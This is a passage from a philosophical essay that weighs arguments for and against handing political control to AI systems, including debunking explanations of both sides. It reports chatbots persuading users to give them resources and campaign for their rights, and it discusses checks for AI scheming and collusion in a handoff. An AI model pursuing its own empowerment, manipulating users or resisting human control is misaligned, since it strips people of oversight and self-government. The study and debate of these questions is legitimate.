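He also argues from past moral mistakes. Nearly every earlier society oppressed people for irrelevant reasons or fought unnecessary wars, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid serious moral mistakes. He thinks we may be making such a mistake about the suffering of wild animals, and may soon make one about digital minds.

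Amodei would rather have AI systems help citizens find common ground and let the citizens decide. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people would ignore the most important advice, because they have already made the moral changes they didn't much mind and the remaining ones are those they resist. He compares a human veto to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves.

The comparison is only partly convincing, since everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess. A veto would also protect people if the AI systems turned out to have the wrong aims. But if the systems were wiser, he is probably right that a veto would make decisions worse on average. Estlund could accept this and still deny that their wisdom gives them authority.

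Bentham's Bulldog gives several replies to the objection that handing control to AI systems would disenfranchise humans. If disenfranchisement were a serious wrong, AI systems that reasoned better about morality would notice and leave people more control. Humans could also keep the solar system while AI systems decided what to do with the rest of the universe. He finds it plausible that democratic participation matters only because of the decisions it produces, and notes that few people object to denying children the vote or think voters must approve cancer treatments.

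His most important answer is that permanent human control would leave almost everyone without a say, because he expects nearly all future minds to be digital. Even if handing over control wronged humans, he thinks it could benefit billions of digital minds for each human who lost influence, and that this benefit would outweigh the wrong.

He attaches six conditions. There should be evidence that the systems aren't scheming, and they should have a record of good decisions at lower stakes. These two conditions would partly address the worry about verification. The systems should also be good at moral philosophy, perhaps as judged by professional philosophers, and willing to revise their values instead of locking them in. They should have stable and coherent preferences, which he thinks current models lack, and be intelligent enough for the decisions they take over. To prevent one company or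 government from using a handoff to seize power, he suggests requiring the leading companies' systems to agree on a plan while investigators check for collusion.

All six conditions concern the quality of the AI systems. A system could meet them all even if the people it governed had never agreed to its rule and couldn't remove it, so Sparrow's and Estlund's objections would remain. The point about digital minds is a better answer to these objections because it starts from the same concern for people who live under a power they can't influence.

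### Swapping the ruler

A debunker can say that all these arguments against AI rule are rationalisations by people who simply want their own kind in charge and find it more respectable to talk about domination. One way to test this is to change the ruler's species and keep everything else the same.

Luck similarly replaces the AI with God, and briefly with benevolent aliens, but neither is human. Suppose instead that several hundred citizens of the imaginary country take a treatment that makes them as intelligent as the AI systems would have been. They govern just as well, with equally good intentions, and people know as much about their aims as they would have known about the AI systems' aims. Nobody can ever remove them or reverse their decisions.

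The political arguments apply unchanged to this elite, so none of them has a premise about species. The elite's members could interfere in anyone's life without answering for it, their knowledge would not entitle them to rule, and ordinary citizens could not follow their reasoning. Amodei's argument was already about human autocrats.

A separate question is whether the rulers' species influences the people who use these arguments. If someone objects to rule by a human elite as strongly as to AI rule, her objection doesn't depend on species. If she objects only to AI rule, domination isn't her reason. Many people would probably object to both but somewhat more to AI rule, and group feeling might explain the extra opposition to AI but not the objection they have to both.

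She may not, however, see the enhanced humans as her own kind. Group feeling could then turn her against them too, and she would pass the test too easily. A second swap avoids this by making the permanent rulers ordinary people from her own country, with her religion and accent, who govern equally well because they have excellent AI advisers and always follow their advice. If she still objects, in-group loyalty can hardly be the reason.

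The French execution of Louis XVI in 1793 is weak evidence that many people would object to a permanent ruler even if he shared their nationality and religion. Louis was as French and as Catholic as most of his subjects, but the revolutionaries also thought he had betrayed them, so they might not have treated a blameless ruler the same way. An experiment would provide better evidence, especially if each participant read about only one kind of ruler, since people who saw several would try to make their answers consistent.

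Someone who passes both tests may still feel some loyalty to humans. But a debunking argument works only if the off-track process leaves her with no better grounds for her preference, and she has shown that she has a reason that doesn't depend on loyalty. The debunker then has to find something wrong with that reason.

### Resistance to bullies

A debunker could try to debunk the dislike of domination itself, and might use the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's evolutionary account of it. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), Boehm notes that chimpanzees, gorillas and bonobos live in hierarchies, while nomadic hunter-gatherers tend to live as political equals. He thinks people in these bands still have the urge to dominate, but the weaker members join forces to keep would-be bullies down, so that in effect the weak dominate the strong. Boehm believes that humans lived like this for thousands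 of generations, until more hierarchical societies began to appear within the last twelve thousand years.

*Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* describes Boehm's hypothesis that alliances of bullied males killed the most aggressive males in their groups. Boehm traces egalitarian behaviour to a "dislike of being dominated" in a passage quoted in P2P Foundation's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchy and State Formation*.

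Not everyone accepts this history. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* notes that some living foragers, such as the Hadza, are markedly egalitarian, but also cites archaeological signs of slavery on the Pacific Northwest coast. Hanson, however, praised Boehm's book on his blog Overcoming Bias as a powerful synthesis, though it slightly complicates his own explanation of the fear of AI. If Boehm is right, people have an old tendency to resist powerful individuals, even ones who aren't strange, and it could produce some of the unease that Hanson attributes to strangeness.

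Boehm's account is less useful to a debunker than it first appears. If our ancestors came to dislike domination because dominant individuals bullied them, the dislike was a response to a real danger, so it is a reasonable, if crude, guide to whether unchecked rulers will mistreat people. An evolved fear of strangers would be a much worse guide, because it would be triggered by many harmless strangers but not by the many tyrants who are familiar.

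The dislike may also be fairly selective. Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues, in *Banding together to avoid exploitation*, report that followers unite in moral opposition to leaders who rely on dominance, but not to those who rely on prestige. People follow a prestigious leader because they want to, and they can stop. A wise and helpful AI might seem more like this kind of leader, but it would differ if it ruled permanently, because nobody could then stop obeying it.

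Sparrow's claim is more exposed to debunking, because he says that domination is bad even when the master is certain to be kind. In Boehm's story, no bully was certain to be kind, so people's dislike of domination could not have become sensitive to whether a master was. A debunker can argue that people would recoil from a perfectly benevolent master even if there were nothing wrong with having one. If objectivism about value is right, this gives Sparrow's supporters a reason to be less sure of their intuition.

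But it would also give them a reason to doubt that owning a slave is wrong if the owner treats him well. Most people are more confident that this is wrong than they are in any theory about prehistoric bands. The debunker can reply that evolution would have made them confident whether or not it is wrong. But her argument then threatens much of ordinary political morality as well as the preference for human rule.

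Boehm's account can also be used to argue against human rule. He thinks humans naturally tend to dominate one another and to resent being dominated, and that equality lasts only while the weak keep working to maintain it. AI systems have no ancestors who fought for rank, so in this respect they might make safer rulers than people, although training could give them a similar drive.

### Self-rule and AI citizens

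If an objection to AI rule applies equally to rule by an enhanced human elite, it supports self-rule and accountability, not rule by humans as such. It gives no reason to object to an AI judge whose rulings people can appeal, or to an AI president whom voters can dismiss. Someone who dislikes even these arrangements, however well they work, needs a different argument.

The objection would also apply to human rule over AI systems if the AI systems had interests of their own. Suppose a country has 10 million humans and 90 million AI systems whose lives can go well or badly, and only the humans can vote. The humans could alter or delete any AI system without answering to the AI systems. Sparrow's argument then implies that human rule over them is wrong, even if the humans are kind. Estlund's question applies to the humans too, and having been there first is not obviously a better answer than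 knowing best.

If everyone in this country got a vote, the AI systems would win whenever the two groups disagreed. Humans could no longer overturn their decisions, so this would be AI rule, brought about by the principle people had used to oppose it. That is close to the gradual handoff Bentham's Bulldog hopes for. Humans would keep their votes and could look for allies among the AI systems, which probably wouldn't all agree. But a permanent minority can still be dominated, so humans could reasonably ask for protections such as a veto over decisions that mainly affect them, and the AI systems could ask for the same.

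Some limits on AI voters would also pass the swap test. A system that could copy itself a million times before an election could create its own majority. Preventing this would be reasonable, because people would equally object to a human party that cloned its supporters. A rule that no AI system may ever vote, whatever its interests and however few copies it makes, would be much harder to defend in this way.

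## Whether the same argument undermines support for AI rule

Instincts, employers and friends can also shape the views of people who would welcome AI rule. Kahane thinks that anyone who tries to strengthen her own view by citing an off-track influence on an opponent's belief should first rule out that the same or a similar influence shaped her own belief. A critic who traces the preference for human rule to loyalty or fear should therefore also consider what draws people to AI rule.

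### Kulveit's account of successionism

Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, looked for the causes of successionism, a more extreme view that sees the replacement of humanity by AI as desirable, heroic or inevitable. Kulveit thinks successionists are wrong, but he sets that question aside and asks why their ideas would spread whether or not they were true.

Ideas can spread because they help people predict or control the world, or because they include an instruction to recruit others. Kulveit focuses on ideas that spread because they relieve cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict.

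Kulveit's main example is someone who builds AI. She knows the basic argument for worrying about AI, that people would struggle to stay in control of minds much more powerful than their own, but her job is to make AI more powerful. Like almost everyone, she wants to think well of herself, so she will be drawn to any idea that lets her do that and keep her job. Kulveit lists four other sources of discomfort: sadness that human skill and achievement will matter less, dread of a catastrophe, the wish to be on the winning side, and the clash between warnings about AI and centuries in which technology mostly made life better. He expects these pressures to be strongest among people socially close to the development of advanced AI, and to grow as such AI gets nearer.

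A new ideology can form without anyone inventing it on purpose. People recombine existing ideas, such as that humans are cruel, that AI systems are our children, or that nothing can stop progress, and repeat the combinations that make them feel better. Kulveit notes that AI builders can also relieve the tension in more ordinary ways, by telling themselves that responsible people should build AI first, that they can make it safer from the inside, or that the risk is low. He considers successionism a less common result of the same pressure.

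If Kulveit is right that support for AI rule spreads because it comforts worried engineers, then its spread does not depend on whether the idea is true, because the idea would comfort them just as much if it were false.

### From replacement to AI rule

An AI builder who expects humans to lose control could also take comfort in believing that AI systems will govern well. That belief may even be easier to accept than successionism, because it doesn't require humans to disappear. All but one of the discomforts on Kulveit's list apply here too.

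| Source of discomfort | Would a belief in good AI rule relieve it? |
|---|---|
| Building something one considers dangerous | Yes, because the builder is helping to create a better government |
| Sadness that human achievement will matter less | Hardly, because people would lose government as well |
| Dread of a catastrophe | Yes, if the AI systems would protect people |
| The wish to be on the winning side | Yes, if a handoff looks inevitable |
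| Warnings about AI that clash with past progress | Yes, because AI rule would be the next improvement |

The comforting ideas apply less well to support for AI rule. Several of those on Kulveit's list are about moral worth, for example that AI minds might be as far above humans as humans are above rodents. A supporter of AI rule need not accept them. She might think that AI systems feel nothing but would still make better judges, which is a claim about competence that people can partly check by comparing verdicts or forecasts.

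Kulveit's account is testable. If relief explains support for AI rule, support should be most common among people who both build AI and think it dangerous, because colleagues who think it safe have much less conflict to relieve. Support should also fade when people leave the industry. No one seems to have run such a survey. Ball and Teslo both have the impression that many people in AI safety favour or expect a handoff. That fits Kulveit's account, but people close to AI also know more about it, and some entered the field because they already hoped for great things from it. The evidence for this causal premise is therefore thinner than the evidence about in-group loyalty, which at least includes experiments.

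Kulveit also explains why an idea spreads through a population, whereas a debunking argument needs to explain why a particular person believes it. Someone might accept a popular argument because it is good. One commenter on the post wondered how much of the account would remain if it described only motivated reasoning, without evolving ideas. Quite a lot would, but the evolutionary version adds a concern that applies even to people who reason honestly. If people repeat comforting arguments and let uncomfortable ones drop, an honest person hears an unrepresentative selection and can reach the wrong conclusion without making any mistake in reasoning.

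### Objections to Kulveit

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that someone could write a very similar post about belief in AI risk. He also thought it bad form to explain political opponents' views psychologically before answering their arguments. Kulveit partly agreed, saying that he had some of the same concerns about the ideas of people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, and that he could have used several ideologies as examples.

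In the same reply, Kulveit said that explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken it, almost whatever the ideology is. If such explanations weaken true and false ideologies alike, then a reader who becomes less sure of AI rule after reading one has been swayed by a process that doesn't track the truth, unless she has also checked that the explanation fits her own case. The same applies to a supporter of human rule who becomes less sure of it after reading about Tajfel's schoolboys.

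Another commenter thought that Kulveit explained away beliefs that people had reasoned their way to. Some philosophers think that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, and careful reflection about value might be such a process. A critic who ignores that possibility could dismiss nearly any belief. The commenter cited the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that belief in AI catastrophe appeals to people partly because they feel they possess a momentous secret. That may be true of some believers, but the commenter denied that it was the main reason most thoughtful ones held the belief, and said the same of successionists.

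Others doubted that successionists feel the discomfort at all. One suggested that most of them trust in progress and have never seriously considered what could go wrong. Another defended building powerful AI, arguing that humans may well destroy themselves without it. This person added that they did not work in AI and so had no such temptation.

Kulveit answers that he doesn't think most ideas spread by relieving discomfort. People stop at red lights, for example, because the rule is useful. Successionism doesn't help anyone predict events, control things or coordinate with others, so he thinks its spread needs another explanation. He accepts that honest reasoning explains part of it, but suspects that part is small. He says questions about value and the distant future are so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, and that without philosophical discipline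 they will find reasons for whatever they already believed. He adds that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he describes.

This answer is less convincing for AI rule. The belief that AI systems would govern well is partly a prediction, and philosophers have taken rule by the wise seriously since Plato. The difficulty of questions about value affects both sides, since people can find profound-sounding reasons for human dignity too.

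Pessimism may also be comforting. One reader of the post wondered whether a very high estimate of the chance of catastrophe was the comfortable belief, because further bad news would hurt less and nobody's personal failure would decide the outcome. An opponent who is certain that AI rule would end in disaster is similarly spared from thinking about the people whom a better government would have saved.

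### Money, prestige and trust in machines

The most obvious debunking explanation for support for AI rule is financial interest. An employee whose shares would rise if governments bought more AI has a reason to think well of AI government. We can only guess how much this shapes anyone's opinion of AI rule, and the executives with perhaps the most to gain, including Amodei and Altman, have publicly rejected a handoff. They may be sincere, or they may be responding to customers' and voters' dislike of the idea. Ministers, judges and civil servants would lose their jobs under AI rule, so a critic could just as easily attribute their opposition to financial interest.

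Deference to prestige may also lead people to support AI rule. Some anthropologists think that humans evolved to defer to highly skilled people because someone who stayed on good terms with the best hunter could learn from him. An AI system that outperforms experts might trigger the same deference, although this too is conjecture. If it does, the instinct is a poor guide to who should rule. Members of a small band could watch a hunter for years, and they followed him mostly in hunting matters. An AI system's brilliance at mathematics is weak evidence of how it would treat people who could not remove it.

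The evidence is best for excessive trust in machines. In some experiments, participants kept favouring an expert system's arguments after seeing its mistakes, or preferred an algorithm's recommendations to those of an equally accurate human. People can therefore favour machines for reasons other than performance, just as participants in the surgery experiment did with the doctor. But these studies concerned single tasks, so they make it only plausible that excessive trust contributes to support for AI rule.

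AI systems can also spread the case for AI rule themselves. Kulveit notes that some chatbots have already persuaded users to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for their rights. He warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. That is a problem for Bentham's Bulldog, who suggests that professional philosophers might judge whether an AI system is good enough at moral philosophy to be trusted with power. The philosophers would have to distinguish an AI that had found better arguments from one that had become better at convincing them.

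### The man who counts blades of grass

Financial interests and misplaced trust discredit the views of particular supporters of AI rule. Evolution is a more general problem, because it also helps to explain the values behind the case for AI rule. Supporters argue that people's lives would go better under AI rule, and some add that the welfare of digital minds counts as much as ours. They must assume that welfare matters, and many must also assume impartiality, the principle that everyone's good counts equally.

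If evolution discredits our concern for the people close to us, extending that concern to strangers or to AI systems does not rescue it. This is a problem for a critic who might say that evolution made us partial to our own kind, and that we should correct the mistake by caring about all minds equally. Kahane gives the example of a man who wants to spend all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone objects that his grass is nothing special, and that if he counts any blades he should count every blade in the world. But if counting the grass in one yard is pointless, so is counting all of it.

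Kahane applies this to an argument by Joshua Greene, who asked whether people can in good conscience ignore distant children just because humans evolved to be emotionally insensitive to them. Kahane points out that people could be consistent by caring about all children or by caring about none. Evolution also explains why anyone cares about the child next door, so if evolutionary origins discredit a feeling, that supports caring about none.

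Once a critic starts, it is hard to see where she should stop:

1. Evolution gave people a preference for their own group, so they are not justified in thinking that humans should rule.
2. Evolution made people put their children and friends first, so they are not justified in thinking that they may.
3. Evolution gave people some concern for others, so they are not justified in thinking that they should help anyone.
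4. Evolution made people mind pain and death, so they are not justified in thinking that these are bad, even for themselves.
5. Nobody is then justified in thinking that one government is better than another.

At the last step, the critic undermines her own case for AI rule. Although she can still predict that AI rulers would prevent wars, she can no longer say why that would be good.

Kahane (2014) argues in *Evolution and Impartiality* that the fourth step is the easiest to support, because we can explain why people mind pain without an elaborate theory about our ancestors. He also shows that a critic who accepts the second step has more or less accepted the fourth. Natural selection could not have favoured parents who put their own children's good first unless those parents also had roughly the right idea of what was good for a child, such as food, safety and freedom from pain, so the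 partiality and the beliefs about welfare must have evolved together.

A few values might survive the debunking argument. Kahane's candidates include a life of ascetic contemplation, celibate communion with God, and a Nietzschean devotion to beauty that might even involve delight in pain. Few supporters of AI rule would want AI systems to govern by any of these.

The slide affects only beliefs about value. A critic can therefore argue that instinct distorts someone's estimate of how AI rulers would behave without doubting that pain is bad. Hanson's explanation of the fear of AI is subject to the slide when he uses it to discredit partiality to humans as a value, but not when he uses it to challenge such an estimate.

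### Impartiality as a product of reason

The critic could try to keep the argument from also undermining support for AI rule by claiming that impartial concern did not come from evolution. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick despaired at his conclusion that it is equally rational to pursue one's own good and to pursue everyone's. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2012), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer argued that evolution explains away the appeal of self-interest but not that of impartiality.

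Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, defend this against critics. They would expect evolution to produce concern for oneself, one's relatives, people one can cooperate with, and members of small groups, typically of no more than 200. Helping strangers at one's own expense usually leaves one with fewer descendants. They conclude that people probably recognize through reasoning that everyone's good matters equally. They call the argument "persuasive but not decisive".

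If they are right, a critic of human rule seems able to dismiss partiality to humans as an instinct while defending impartiality as an insight. But their account would not lead us to expect loyalty to a group of about eight billion people, nearly all of them strangers to one another, either. By their test, a person who wants human rule out of concern for all of humanity is in nearly as good a position as someone who cares about all minds. The critic can answer that loyalty to humanity is just tribal feeling extended to a larger group, but an opponent of impartiality can say the same about concern for all minds.

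Crisp (2025), in an article also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, makes a similar point about self-interest. Evolution should produce people who somewhat favour themselves and their relatives. Pure egoism is a different view, so it can escape the debunking argument about as well as pure impartiality can. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that looking after oneself nearly always helps spread one's genes, while sacrificing oneself for strangers seldom does.

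People may also have acquired impartial concern from their culture. *The Cultural Evolution of Extended Benevolence* (2021) uses modern social science to defend Darwin's explanation of how human sympathy could come to extend to all nations and races, and even to all sentient beings. A cultural origin need not be off-track, since one generation can pass on good reasoning to the next. But a critic who defends impartiality this way cannot dismiss the priority of humans just because children learn it from adults. The essay also counts democracy among the institutions that express extended benevolence, so the same history may also explain people's attachment to governing themselves.

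Crisp has nevertheless come to favour impartiality over self-interest, on grounds that depend less on evolution. He imagines visiting two distant planets. On one, rational beings are willing to sacrifice something valuable for no reason. On the other, they give up their own good for others and attach no importance to who benefits. Crisp finds the rationality of the first group more doubtful. He concludes that value is a more secure basis for a judgement than whose good is at stake.

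A critic could use this against someone who wants human rulers even though everyone would be worse off under them, because she seems to be sacrificing value to keep humans in charge. But she may believe that self-government is itself part of a good life. If it is, people who gave it up for nothing would be wasting value.

Even if the principle of impartiality comes from reason, it leaves open what anyone's good consists of, as Kahane points out and de Lazari-Radek and Singer admit. A finance minister who knew that she must weigh all citizens' interests equally, but not what those interests were, could not write a budget. The critic therefore still has to defend the belief that suffering is bad against the debunking argument.

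Kahane argues that every way of rescuing it also rescues partiality:

- **Appeal to reason.** The critic can say that people see by reflection that suffering is bad, whatever evolution did. Many people would say that their loyalties survive reflection too.
- **Appeal to conviction.** She can assume that suffering really is bad, and then explain why evolution would have led people to believe it. Her opponent can assume that loyalty to humans is good and do the same.
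- **Rejection of objectivism.** On a view like Street's, evolutionary origins do not discredit the belief about suffering, but they do not discredit a final preference for human rule either. Kahane thinks impartiality would also become much harder to defend, because moral truth would depend on attitudes that are mostly partial.

He may overstate how equally the appeal to conviction supports the two beliefs. Nearly everyone is surer that agony is bad than that humans should rule, and a belief that starts out stronger can survive more doubt. A critic could therefore reasonably keep the first belief and give up the second. But natural selection would strongly favor certainty that agony is bad, so the certainty may have the same origin as the belief. If she trusts it anyway, she accepts that a strong conviction can outweigh a debunking argument, and she has little basis for objecting to someone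 who feels equally sure that humans should rule.

### Degrees of evolutionary influence

Values vary widely between cultures and periods, so natural selection cannot straightforwardly explain all of them. Kahane considers whether people could estimate how strongly evolution has shaped each belief and lower their confidence in proportion. This would avoid general scepticism, and it fits the probabilistic view of debunking.

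A critic of human rule would probably have to discount her own premise more than her opponent's, though. Her belief that pain is bad would be among those most heavily influenced by evolution. The preference for human rule would probably come lower, since children put humans first much less than adults do and tests for an inherited hostility to outsiders have had disappointing results. She could reply that the belief about pain can withstand a larger discount because it starts out nearly certain, but that raises again the question of where the certainty came from. Kahane expects that if evolution undermines only some of our values, these will still include very many of the most basic ones.

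### Debunking by known bias

A critic can avoid these problems by relying on a known bias instead of evolution, as in the experiment with identical CVs. That experiment gives no one a reason to doubt that pain is bad.

This approach still leaves an argument against some people's preference for human rule. It applies to someone who claims to care only about results but wants a human in charge even when the results are the same, and to someone who would defend whichever arrangement she was born under, if she agrees that being born under an arrangement has no bearing on whether it is better. Both are making a mistake by their own standards and should be less confident in their preference. The argument does not affect someone who openly holds that a ruler's species matters, or someone who objects just as strongly to human rulers whom nobody can remove.

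The same argument works equally well against supporters of AI rule. Suppose a supporter says that AI should rule because the wisest should govern. She can test this reason by imagining an equally wise and trustworthy elite of enhanced humans permanently in power. If that idea appals her, wisdom was not her whole reason, and she may simply find machines appealing. Similarly, an employee of an AI company can ask himself whether he would accept permanent rule by a competitor's system that met all the same conditions. If he would accept only his own company's system, pride or money probably influences his view.

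### If both sides lose their support

If critics succeed equally against both sides, the two sides can't go back to arguing from their intuitions. Kahane explains why with the example of a cult whose members agree that their leader is great but disagree about what makes him so. If they discover that they believe all of this only because someone brainwashed them, they should conclude that they have no reason to think him great in any way, and it would be absurd to resume the disagreement.

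Debunking only one side can be badly misleading. Suppose a woman has an intuition that people should govern themselves and another that the wisest should govern. She treats each as tripling the odds in its favour, so the two cancel out and her probability that human rule is better is 0.5. She then reads a good debunking explanation of the first intuition and decides that it should multiply the odds by only 1.5. Her probability falls to

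1.5 / (1.5 + 3) ≈ 0.33.

A week later she reads an equally good explanation of the second intuition, and her probability returns to 0.5. If she had stopped after the first essay, or had read the other one first, her political view would have depended on which essay she read.

Debunking both intuitions equally can still change a person's view, and the change is larger the more one intuition outweighed the other. If her intuition about self-government had multiplied the odds by 6, she would have started at about 0.67. Once she decided that neither intuition carried any information, she would have moved to 0.5.

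Crisp recommends suspending judgement whenever equally capable people disagree, as they do about AI rule. He admits that people's own views will still seem true to them, but he thinks they can stop treating this as a sign that they are right and pay more attention to what their opponents say. A country cannot suspend government in the same way, because somebody will be in charge while people decide. People still have a reason to avoid an irreversible choice as long as some of their values survive the debunking argument. If none survive, they have no reason to wait or to hurry.
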